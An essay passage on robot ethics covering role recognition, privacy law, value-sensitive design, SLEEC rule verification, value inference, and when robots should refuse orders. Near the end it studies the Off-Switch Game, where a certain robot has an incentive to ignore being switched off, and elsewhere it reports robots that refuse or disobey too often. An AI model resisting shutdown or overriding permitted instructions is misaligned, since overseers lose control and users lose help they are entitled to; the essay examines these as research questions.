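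Often the stereotype doesn't provide even that small gain. According to *Designing Robot Identity* (2024), hotel receptionists and medical professionals have each included roughly equal numbers of men and women, yet people think of the first job as feminine and the second as masculine. A robot that learned from what people say about these jobs would acquire a bias that doesn't match who does them.

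However, treating people differently is not always unfair, and it is easier to defend when it is based on what they need. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) discusses a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital and has to give some people special assistance in an emergency. The paper accepts that this systematically favours one group, but describes keeping different distances from men and women as less useful.

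A robot may also recognise a role correctly but apply the usual norm instead of the local one. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots, reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. Some of the models that had followed the original serving rule also followed the reversed one, so they were not relying only on custom.

A different kind of error can occur when a person has two roles. Suppose a nurse on the ward is also Mr Novak's daughter. Wen and colleagues' system can store several pairs of roles for the same two individuals, but it checks only for prohibitions. If it lists her as both a nurse and a visitor, the prohibition for visitors will stop the robot from answering her even when she is on duty. If it lists her only as a nurse, she can read her father's records on her day off. The norm therefore needs another condition, such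 as that she is on duty and assigned to him, and the robot needs access to the rota to check it.

### Privacy and the law

The methods that identify roles most reliably can also reveal the most about people. A robot that recognises every face in the corridor can track who visited Mr Novak, how often and for how long, while one that only reads the badges staff hold up to it collects almost no information about visitors.

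The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A robot is therefore not allowed to guess a visitor's religion from her face to greet her suitably. The list doesn't include roles such as nurse or visitor, and recognising a uniform probably doesn't count as biometric categorisation, because clothes are not a bodily characteristic.

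Estimating age or sex from a face is probably high-risk under the Act, because the Act puts systems that infer sensitive or protected characteristics from biometric data in that category. High-risk systems carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. Checking the face of every passer-by against a database is likely to be high-risk too, as a form of remote biometric identification.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, such systems are generally legal but classed as high-risk, and whoever uses them must inform the people exposed to them. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a robot could still look for signs that a patient is in pain.

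In the hospital corridor, the ban protects the nurse, who is at work, but not the visitor. A robot that watched visitors' faces for signs of distress would have to exclude staff, so it would need to know who was staff before it analysed anyone's expression. If it used face recognition to find out, it would have to scan the visitors' faces as well.

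## How can a robot take human values into account?

A robot that recognises the nurse and knows the ward's norms can still face a situation that nobody foresaw when those norms developed. In such situations, people rely on the values behind the norms, such as safety, privacy or independence.

"Recognising values" can mean different things. Designers may find out what people care about and design the robot accordingly, in which case the robot itself need not represent any values. The robot may instead estimate what a person cares about from their behaviour. Or it may start with a list of values and reason with them when following its norms would lead to a bad decision.

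### Designing for values

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing *value-sensitive design* in the 1990s. Designers using this method work out who will be affected by a product, including people who never use it, and which values are at stake. They interview and observe those people and examine how each technical choice helps or harms the values. For example, a robot can use an infrared sensor to detect that somebody is in the bathroom, while a camera would also show what she is doing.

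Landuyt (2026) objects in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* that the method lacks specific normative content. A team could follow every step and still decide that efficiency matters most. Aimee van Wynsberghe fills this gap for care robots with the ethics of care, a philosophical tradition that focuses on the relationship between carers and the people they look after.

*Care Centered Value Sensitive Design* lists what designers should examine: the setting, the care practice (such as lifting or feeding), the people involved, the type of robot, and how four moral elements appear in the practice. These elements are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity, and they come from the political theorist Joan Tronto. The type of robot depends on whether it enhances a carer's abilities, assists the carer or replaces the carer.

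A robot that brings hospital patients their tablets may well be more competent than a tired nurse, since it is less likely to confuse two similar boxes. But a nurse on a medicine round also shows attentiveness by noticing that a patient hasn't eaten, and can show reciprocity by responding if the patient says the tablets make her sick. University of Twente's *Designing robots with care* adds that a robot cannot persuade a patient to take her drugs, although this point is somewhat weaker now that robots can talk fluently.

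A designer might therefore let the robot carry the tablets and check the labels while the nurse hands them over. In a private home at night, where there may be nobody else to do it, the same analysis could favour a robot that hands over the tablets itself. Van Wynsberghe accepts this kind of result and argues that designers must reassess each case.

Van Wynsberghe extends the method to service robots only where they take part in a genuine care practice, which probably excludes a robot butler that serves drinks. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* explains step by step how to apply it to a healthcare robot, but Landuyt still considers the method largely theoretical. Whatever the designers decide, the robot cannot tell when a new ward differs from the one they studied.

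### From a principle to a rule

A more detailed approach uses *SLEEC rules*, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, carers and users start with a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and look for something the robot can detect or do to represent it, such as asking for a person's agreement. They write a simple rule, look for situations in which it would do harm, and add an "unless" clause for each. They then check the rule again, because a new clause can cause new harm.

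One worked example concerns a robot that helps people dress:

*When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,*

- *unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,*
- *unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.*

The basic rule serves autonomy. The first exception protects privacy, and the second recognises that a refusal could upset somebody badly. If both exceptions apply, the later one takes priority. The experts could add more exceptions, such as allowing the robot to open the curtains at night if the lights are off. They might also reconsider the second exception, because it rewards shouting and removes the privacy protection from a confused, distressed person who may need it most.

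### Checking the rules with software

Rules from so many people can easily contradict one another. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show how software can find such problems. Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

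- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

One program translates the rules into a formal language of events and clock ticks, compares them in pairs, and finds a conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within two minutes but must also wait three more minutes before calling.

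A second program checks the whole set of rules against lists of things the robot must be able to do and things it must never allow. It finds a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot may not call for help for exactly the person who needs it most. The revised rule is:

*When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user is responsive and does not agree, in which case do not call for one minute.*

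The robot now needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, but it also means that a clear refusal is protected only for that minute, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict without weakening that protection. Calinescu and colleagues describe such a priority for the alarm when they explain how the robot would apply the rules.

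Software can also check a model of the robot against its rules. In one design, the robot took too long to stop fetching ingredients for a meal after the user fell. The software produced a sequence of events in which more than four minutes passed before the call.

These checks depend on what people have put into the program, so they would miss a harm that nobody listed. The second check caught the unconscious user only because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to get help for her.

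Other research concerns how a robot can use the rules while it works. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) puts the rules in a precise logical form that standard reasoning programs can process. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic to resolve ethical dilemmas. Fuzzy logic would suit a condition such as "distressed", which comes in degrees.

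De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, tested nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Their software watches the robot and intervenes to keep its behaviour within the rules. One rule applies when a patient has stopped exercising. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, with these exceptions:

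| Unless the patient… | The robot… |
|---|---|
| did fewer repetitions than expected | encourages the patient |
| has already had encouragement | asks on its screen how the patient is and what they would like |
| has physical problems from the exercise | suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

In simulation and on a real robot, the software kept the robot to its rules and added negligible running time. People can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot.

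The test shows that the software can enforce the rules, but the rules may still be wrong. In this rule, De Sanctis and colleagues had the robot encourage the patient before checking for physical problems, so that it would not interrupt a session just because the patient lacked motivation. The robot might therefore encourage a patient to continue when she has stopped because her knee hurts. The researchers leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software.

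### Inferring what a person cares about

Experts who write rules in advance do not know the person who will live with the robot, but the robot could learn about her by watching what she chooses.

Suppose Mrs Hall, who is 84 and lives alone, has a stairlift but often walks upstairs. The robot starts by treating it as equally likely that she puts independence first or safety first. It assumes that she would walk 80% of the time if she puts independence first and 30% of the time if she puts safety first. If she walks three times in a row, the odds that she puts independence first rise to (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

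Nearly all of that certainty comes from assumptions. Mrs Hall may find the lift noisy or have forgotten how to use it, so she would take the stairs regardless of her values. She may think the stairs are safer than they are, so her choice reflects a mistaken belief. Or she may have decided once and carried on out of habit, in which case three trips are hardly more informative than one.

Even without such complications, choices reveal less than they seem to. A common model gives the probability that she walks as

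*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*S* − *L*)))

where *S* is how much she values taking the stairs, *L* is how much she values taking the lift, and *β* is how consistently she acts on her preferences. If she walks 73% of the time, then *β*(*S* − *L*) is about 1. This fits a difference in value of 1 with a consistency of 1, but it fits a difference of 10 with a consistency of 0.1 equally well. The robot can't tell a mild preference that she follows steadily from a strong one that she follows erratically, unless it assumes something about her consistency.

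Corrections are often more informative than choices because they show that she prefers something else to what the robot is doing at that moment, but they can still mislead. If the robot takes her elbow on the stairs and she pushes its hand away, she may want to manage alone, or her elbow may be sore. The robot would do better to ask her why, because if its model includes independence but not sore elbows, it will mistake a sore elbow for a wish to manage alone and may stop offering help altogether.

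### Reasoning with values when a norm gives a bad answer

A robot that cannot break a norm has the same weakness as bollards that keep cars out of a park. The bollards protect the people inside, but they also block the ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. *Value-based reasoning*, which grew partly out of research on legal argument, is meant to let a robot work out when and how it should break a norm.

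The robot lists its possible actions and marks whether each one promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Each mark provides an argument for or against the action. An argument can defeat another only if the value behind it ranks at least as high as the value behind the other. Two robots that rank the values differently can therefore reach different decisions even if they reason equally well.

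Suppose Mrs Hall's robot has a norm against telling anyone outside the flat what happens there. One evening she takes her blood-pressure tablets twice by mistake and becomes dizzy.

| Action | Safety | Privacy | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | Demoted | Unchanged | Kept |
| Ring the neighbour | Promoted | Demoted | Broken |
| Ring her nurse | Promoted | Unchanged | Broken |

If safety ranks above privacy, the argument that silence endangers her defeats the argument that a call would expose her affairs, so the robot should break the norm. Either call would protect her, so the robot chooses between them on privacy and rings the nurse, who already knows about her medicines.

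A robot that ranked privacy first would also ring the nurse, because doing so doesn't reduce privacy. The ranking matters only if the nurse doesn't answer. Then the first robot would ring the neighbour and the second would stay silent. Drivers reason similarly when they cross the centre line to pass a parked van. If nothing is coming, breaking the rule doesn't reduce safety.

Unlike weighting each norm, this approach counts a broken norm against an action only when the action harms something the norm is meant to protect. But the simplest version ignores how much an action promotes or demotes a value. If safety ranks first, the robot might ring the neighbour about every stumble. Adding degrees would help, but someone would again have to supply numbers.

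The robot also has to predict the consequences of its actions correctly, and people may find it hard to rely on a robot that can set aside any norm. By contrast, engineers can check SLEEC rules thoroughly before anyone uses the robot, but the rules cover only exceptions that somebody thought of.

Researchers have proposed deriving the ranking of values from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which often show one value taking priority over another. These sources can reveal which values a society tends to put first, but Mrs Hall may rank them differently.

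### When one person's values conflict

Mrs Hall's own wishes may conflict, since she wants to use the stairs alone but also wants not to fall. More generally, Torras writes in *Ethics of Social Robotics* that a robot which monitors people's health and makes decisions about it has to respect their right to control their own lives, including by refusing treatment. How far it should follow their wishes may depend on their state of mind, which is hard to assess and changes over time.

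Good design can sometimes remove the conflict. A second handrail would make the stairs safer without reducing Mrs Hall's independence. Design changes like this are the best answer where they are available, but they can't resolve the conflict if she refuses her insulin.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, apply SLEEC rules to a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a person refuses medicine from a care robot. People make the moral choice in advance and the robot carries it out:

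| Medicine | Circumstances | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Gives the medicine and calls for support immediately |
| Critical | Moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals | Does not give it, but counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals | Calls for support and resets the count |

These rules settle the conflict by how important the medicine is, regardless of the person's state of mind. The robot responds the same way to someone who understands exactly what insulin does and refuses it as to someone who is confused. Many people would say that whether the robot should respect the refusal depends on this difference.

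The rules also changed when Townsend and colleagues translated them into code. The code allows a delay only when urgency is low, so a medicine of moderate urgency falls under the one-minute limit. The instruction to wait two hours became a two-hour deadline. A program that checks for conflicts between rules might not detect these changes, because the coded rules can be consistent with one another and still differ from the English versions.

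Townsend and colleagues suggest that the people who set such priorities should imagine themselves behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing rules without knowing what position they will occupy. This is a good way to be fair between people, but it is less helpful when one person's own values conflict. The decision should then depend on how she would balance her safety against her independence, and the veil hides that.

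A robot that infers a person's values from their behaviour can adapt to that individual, but it sees only which value prevailed on each occasion. Torras gives the example of a man on a diet who sets his robot to distract him from eating between meals. If the robot learned from his snacking, it might conclude that he wanted snacks and start to fetch them. His setting conflicts with his behaviour, and somebody has to decide which the robot should follow. The setting should take priority because he chose it to control the snacking, though he should be able to change his mind about the diet.

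A robot that uses value-based reasoning can at least represent both of Mrs Hall's values and tell her which one it ranked second. But a single ranking may not suit her, because she may put independence first on the stairs and safety first in the bath. A separate ranking for each situation would be more accurate, but it would soon resemble a list of rules with exceptions.

It therefore seems best to ask Mrs Hall while she is well and turn her answers into personal rules for the robot. She might say that it should not call anyone after a fall if she can speak clearly and tells it not to, unless she has hit her head. Software could then check this rule against the smoke-alarm rule and the other rules. Calinescu and colleagues regard such personal adjustments as an open problem, because an individual's preferences may be unknown until the robot is in use, and later changes must not invalidate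 the earlier checks. Somebody should also ask her again from time to time, particularly after a bad fall.

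## When should a robot refuse an instruction?

Even a robot that knows Mrs Hall's wishes well will sometimes get an order it shouldn't carry out. *Noncompliance* is a robot's decision not to carry out an instruction it has understood. The term doesn't cover a vacuum robot that fails to hear "stop" over its own motor.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses ten cases. In one, a blind person at a green light tells a robot guide dog to go, but a driver is running the red light. In another, a patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. In a third, a man with alcoholism asks his household robot for a beer.

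They sort the grounds for refusing into objective, normative and practical ones. The guide dog and the nurse robot have objective grounds, because there is evidence that refusing is necessary. The household robot has normative grounds. A cleaning robot has practical grounds for ignoring a spill when another robot is due to clean it.

For the person who gave the order, it matters more whether they can overrule the robot. The answers that Slavkovik and colleagues give depend mainly on who or what the refusal protects:

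| Instruction | Reason to refuse | Can the person overrule the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich when there is no food | The task is impossible | No |
| Bring water while another patient may be dying | Danger to someone else | No |
| Drive a taxi off-road | Damage to the robot | In an emergency |
| Clean a spill assigned to another robot | Efficiency | In an emergency |
| Make an illegal U-turn on an empty street | The law | Yes |
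| Send phishing emails | Ethics | Yes |
| Bring a beer to a man with alcoholism | His own good | Yes |

The paper gives two answers for the guide dog, so the table leaves it out. It states that the handler should have no choice, since obeying would lead directly to serious harm, but also that people should be able to overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. These answers are consistent if the right to overrule depends on whether the person knows about the danger. A handler who doesn't know a car is there has not accepted the risk of being hit by it. The robot should hold her back and tell her about the car, and she is then unlikely to want to insist.

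### What makes a refusal responsible

Slavkovik and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a machine that doesn't comply, because it only has to ignore people. A robot that refuses responsibly also gives its reasons and, in some cases, lets people overrule it. If a task is impossible, the robot should report what it tried and what happened. If the task is dangerous, it should provide a safety analysis, and if the task would break a norm, it should name the norm and explain why it exists.

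The person has to show that they have the authority to overrule the robot and accept liability for the result. If the robot's objection is normative, the two must also discuss it first.

Accepting liability works well for the U-turn, because the passenger can pay the fine, but badly for phishing emails, because the victims haven't agreed to anything. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to overrule a robot that is protecting bystanders, partly because the bystanders can't consent to the risk. The same argument applies to phishing victims, so the table's entry for phishing should also be "no".

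A robot that questioned every order would be slow and tiresome, so robots also need to know when to check. Designers can give a robot a fixed list of suspicious orders, or thresholds that trigger a check, such as a low battery or an interrupted task. The robot can also check orders at random and learn which kinds tend to cause trouble. Random checks would find rare dangers slowly. If one order in a thousand is dangerous and the robot checks one in twenty, it will examine a dangerous order about once in every 20,000 orders.

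### The checks an order has to pass

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. Because each condition can fail separately, the robot can give a different reply for each. If a patient asks a hospital robot for water, the replies might be:

| Condition | What the robot checks | Possible reply if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
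| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | "I don't know how to do that." |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "My gripper is broken, so I can't carry a glass." |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "Someone needs urgent help, so I've asked a nurse to bring your water." |
| Role | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | "I only do deliveries for the pharmacy, but I can call a nurse." |
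| Permissibility | Do the norms allow it? | "You can't drink before your operation." |

They built a simple version for a Nao robot. For role and permissibility, it uses a rule that looks roughly like this:

O(*A*) and not P(*not A*) → the robot adopts *A* as a goal

The robot adopts an action as a goal if it is obliged to perform the action and has no permission to leave it undone. In standard deontic logic, the second condition would follow from the first. Here it does not, because the obligation comes from the speaker's role and the permission comes from safety. A supervisor's wish obliges the robot to act, unless the goal is reserved for an administrator, but the robot may refuse anything that could harm a person or the robot itself.

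In a demonstration, a person told the Nao to walk forward when it was standing at the edge of a surface. The robot had a program for walking, the speaker had the necessary authority, and the robot hadn't yet detected the edge, so it accepted the goal. The walking program then switched on the sonar, which found no floor ahead, and the goal failed. The robot replied that it couldn't walk forward because there was no support.

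The person repeated the order. This time the robot had already recorded that the floor was missing and inferred that walking could cause harm, so it never adopted the goal and objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated the promise as an exception to the safety rule and walked when it was given the order again.

Briggs and Scheutz's robot could not check whether the person who promised to catch it would do so. That is acceptable when only the robot can fall, but a robot carrying a patient would need better evidence than a promise. Briggs and Scheutz present the system as a proof of concept, and they wrote the program's explanations by hand.

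The order of the checks also affects what a refusal implies. In this system, the robot checks whether it knows how to do something before checking whether it should. If somebody asks it to pick the lock on a resident's drawer, it will reply that it doesn't know how, which suggests that it would do it if taught. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) recommends that robots give the moral reason for refusing even when they also can't do the task, so that they don't seem to condone the request.

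### Refusing without leaving the person stuck

Guide dogs learn *intelligent disobedience*, which means refusing a command when they notice a danger the handler doesn't know about, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop. *See Spot Guide* (2024) compared a guide dog's skills with those of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and listed intelligent disobedience only as "possible" for the robot.

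*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does something similar on a small scale. Before each movement, it predicts where it and the person will be next and rules out movements that would cause a collision. In simulation with perfect sensors, adding this filter to an already trained robot reduced collisions from 8.2 to 1.4 per trip. With noisy sensors, collisions fell only from 4.0 to 3.2. Training the robot with a partial filter brought them down to 1.5. The filter looks only one step ahead, so it can avoid a doorpost but probably not a speeding car.

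A robot that prevents harm can still fail the person if they never reach their destination. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes this problem mathematically. A handler proposes actions, and the robot obeys or disobeys. The robot gains a point for refusing a harmful order, loses one for refusing a harmless order or obeying a harmful one, and gets nothing for reaching the destination.

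Under this scheme, the robot earns the most points in what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a set of situations from which no safe action leads to the goal. For example, if the handler is on a traffic island where every crossing is dangerous, the robot could keep refusing to cross and collecting points, and the handler would be safe but would never get home. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the pair will reach the goal if a safe route exists and both act optimally. But they assume that the surroundings don't change and that neither side makes mistakes, and they warn that a trap is especially dangerous for a real robot, which may eventually obey a harmful order by mistake.

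The robot in their basic game can't suggest another route, but a useful guide would have to. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) gives a much lower-stakes example. A person and a handheld robot are laying red and black tiles in a pattern. If the person moves the robot towards the black tiles when no more are needed, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack.

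### Disobeying to serve someone better

People also give orders that don't match what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot can sometimes serve a person better by disobeying such orders. In the paper's model, the robot's goal is to achieve the outcome the person wants, but only the person knows how much each feature of that outcome matters. The person gives a series of orders, most but not all of them well chosen. The robot estimates the person's preferences from these orders, then takes the action that best fits the estimate.

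Suppose Mr Ito asks his robot for his thin coat on a freezing day. From his earlier orders, the robot is 95% sure that he is happier in his thick coat in such weather, and he asks for the coat he would be happier in 80% of the time. His order shifts the odds in favour of the thick coat from 19 to 1 to

(19 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.8) = 4.75 to 1

The robot is still 83% sure that he would be happier in the thick coat, so on this reasoning it should bring that one.

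Milli and colleagues measure the benefit of disobedience by the *autonomy advantage*

Δ = E[*R*(robot's action) − *R*(person's order)]

where *R* is the value of an action to the person and E means the average over what may happen. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, because it can never do better than the person's own judgement. They prove that the best possible robot never has a negative Δ, and that blind obedience is best only for a person who never makes a mistake.

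The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Mr Ito may want the thin coat because it is black and he is going to a funeral. If the model includes warmth and weight but not colour, the robot will confidently bring the wrong coat.

In simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and some served the person worse than a robot that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features did much less harm. It made robots obey more often than they needed to, but they still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature such as colour matters should therefore include it.

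A robot can also test its own model of a person's preferences. A good model should be able to explain almost any single order with some set of preferences. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and check whether its model could explain each one separately. If it often couldn't, the model probably lacked a feature, and the robot kept obeying. This check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm after the first ten orders when none were.

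They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right when the instruction is about which coat to wear, but less so when a guide robot can see an approaching car. Their robot also can't ask questions. If it could ask Mr Ito, "Won't you be cold in that one?", he could answer in a few seconds, and that would probably settle the matter.

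### Learning when to refuse

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, created the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which a robot learns both when and how to refuse. A simulated person gives it orders, some of them risky. The robot receives an imprecise estimate of the risk, along with numbers for the person's trust and mood. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse in one of four styles:

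- *plain*, without a reason
- *explanatory*, with a neutral reason
- *empathic*, with a reason that expresses concern
- *constructive*, with an offer to do something safer

The simulated people differ in their tolerance of risk, impatience, receptiveness and consistency. The robots trained with four of these characters. In one comparison, a trained robot did much better at preventing harm than two simple rules:

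| Policy | Risky orders that led to harm | Refusals per episode | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 70.2% | 0 | none made |
| Refuse above a fixed level of risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Trained robot | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

The trained robot prevented nearly all the harm, but more than a fifth of its refusals were unnecessary. A household might well switch off a robot that refused so often.

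Kuzmenko and Shvai then compared four training methods over several runs. Depending on the method, 1.3% to 1.9% of risky orders from the familiar characters led to harm. With three new characters and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, the rates rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%. The robot trained with *action masking*, which removes dangerous actions from its options, still had rates of 1.3% and 8.3%, although Kuzmenko and Shvai claim in their abstract that the method "eliminates unsafe compliance".

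Removing the options to ask and to propose alternatives was especially damaging. Harm from familiar characters' risky orders rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and a combined score for refusing only when necessary, and always when necessary, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

The benchmark also includes a study in which 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, read ten short scenarios with a clearly risky request, such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, they saw one of three responses and rated it. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. Participants judged the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathetic.

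These ratings show that people prefer a robot that refuses a dangerous request considerately to one that obeys it. They can't show how much the explanation helped, because no participant saw a robot refuse without one. All the requests were also risky, so nobody rated a robot that refused without good reason.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also report that, in their simulation, explanations help sustain trust. But their formula for the simulated person's trust adds a bonus whenever the robot explains a refusal, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

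### Wording a refusal

A refusal on moral grounds threatens the requester's face, or public self-image, because it expresses disapproval of the request. Jackson, Wen and Williams expected people to prefer a robot whose bluntness matched the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot either mildly asked whether the student should be making this request or rebuked the student.

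A refusal whose force doesn't match the seriousness of the request could make the robot seem too polite, too direct or too harsh, and less likeable. People find a scolding excessive when someone wants a hint, and a gentle question too weak when someone wants to look through a wallet.

The wording mattered less for people's moral judgements. Jackson and colleagues' data favoured, by about five to one, the view that only the request affected how permissible complying seemed. The researchers had predicted that a rebuke would make it seem less permissible.

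A robot doesn't have to copy human manners exactly when it refuses an order. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) examined which human politeness strategies suit a robot in that situation. People expected the robot to adjust how polite it was, but not to talk exactly as a human would.

### Questions that imply willingness

A robot that asks a question instead of refusing can mislead people about what it is willing to do. In a video described in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), a person tells a robot to knock over "the computer". There are two computers, so the robot asks whether it should knock over the left one or the right one. The question suggests that it is willing to knock over at least one.

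Dialogue systems usually ask for clarification as soon as they find an ambiguous phrase, before any other part of the program has checked whether the action is acceptable. A robot may therefore ask which computer a person means even if it would refuse the instruction for any of them. Listeners assume that a speaker asks only for information that matters, so the question can suggest that the robot intends to comply.

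Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, changed the order of these steps. Their program simulates every possible meaning of the command and sets aside those that the robot can't or mustn't carry out. What it does next depends on how many remain:

| Command | Meanings that remain | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook", with a red and a green one present | Two | Asks which one |
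| "Get the vase", when the robot mustn't touch the fragile one | One | Says it assumes the plastic vase, and fetches it |
| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Explains that it can't destroy either |

An experiment tested the new program's response on 80 people. In a video, a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal "the cash box" for him. In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green or the red box. In the other, it says that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

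Jackson and Williams report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit the predicted difference than no difference. The factor was about 12,900 for viewers of the refusal being less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible, about 7,700 for the refusal seeming more appropriate, and about 800 for the robot seeming more intelligent. Viewers of the refusal also considered the theft less permissible themselves, with a factor of 18.7. This may be because the question weakened the norm against stealing, the refusal strengthened it, or both.

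The new method can still choose the wrong object if the robot has overlooked the right one. For example, if the person wants a third vase that is behind the curtain, the robot will fetch the plastic vase instead. Jackson and Williams accept this because the robot has already checked that the action is permissible, but they suggest asking for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

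This is consistent with the benchmark, in which asking questions helped a great deal. A question is misleading only when the robot would refuse whatever the answer. A robot may reasonably ask "Are there any children in the kitchen?" before it carries hot oil through, because it will carry the oil if the answer is no.

### Is a refusing robot paternalistic or dangerous?

When Briggs and Scheutz presented their robot, the British tabloid the Mirror called it "terrifying", according to New America's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* responded with a good argument against making robots always obey: they could never realistically obey everybody they meet, any more than computers do. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not let a child accidentally switch it to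 manual control.

A robot that can refuse instructions may refuse its rightful user by mistake. In an interview for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs agreed with a comparison to soldiers, who learn to follow orders but are also supposed to use their judgement when an order seems illegal. But a robot can't be held accountable for a wrongful refusal as a soldier can, so its owner needs some other protection, such as the power to overrule it.

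The charge of paternalism is strongest when a refusal protects only the person who gave the order. Slavkovik and colleagues largely accept it, since they would let people overrule such refusals. The robot could mention the man's drinking once and then bring the beer if he insists. But if he had told the robot while sober never to bring him beer, he would have a good claim to have that earlier instruction respected, like the dieter who set his robot to distract him from snacks.

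One paper describes a medical robot that refuses a risky surgical approach the surgeon considers necessary, and treats this as protecting users from themselves. But the patient bears the risk, so the surgeon can't accept it on the patient's behalf merely by insisting. The robot should check whether the patient has agreed.

How much a person depends on the robot also matters. If someone can walk to the fridge, a robot that refuses to fetch them a beer is only declining to help, but if they can't get out of bed, the robot is deciding what they may drink. A robot therefore needs stronger reasons to refuse people who have no other way to get what they want, and designers often build care robots for such people.

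### Declining a task and resisting a stop

A robot's mistaken refusal to start a task is usually much easier to put right than a mistaken refusal to stop. If a robot declines to fetch a man a beer, he can ask somebody else, but a robot that ignores "stop" keeps acting against someone's will.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explains that many designs for rational agents create strong incentives for self-preservation, even without a built-in instinct for it. For example, a robot butler whose only goal is to serve the drinks has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't serve them if it were off.

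Uncertainty about what people want can change this. Suppose the butler is about to clear the table. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the host wants this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that the host doesn't, which would cost 10. The host makes the wrong decision about stopping it one time in ten. The expected values are:

| | Ignores the switch | Lets the host decide |
|---|---|---|
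| Butler is 70% sure | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 6 |
| Butler is certain | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The unsure butler does better by letting the host stop it, because the host's decision gives it new information. The certain butler expects that letting the host stop it can only make things worse, since the host might be mistaken. Certainty is therefore dangerous in a robot, particularly because it may only mean that the robot's model has left something out, as with Mr Ito's coat.

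It would be safer if stopping did not depend on such a calculation. In the process that Slavkovik and colleagues describe, the robot deliberates again when a person tries to overrule it. That is reasonable for a beer or a U-turn, but the robot should obey a command to stop without deliberating. On a hospital ward, it should probably obey that command from anyone, including visitors, since an unnecessary stop usually causes only a short delay.

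However, a robot told to stop should not always freeze on the spot. If a guide robot gets the command halfway across a road, it should first take its handler to the nearest kerb. A robot lowering a patient into a chair should finish before it lets go.

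## When may a robot compete, bluff or deceive?

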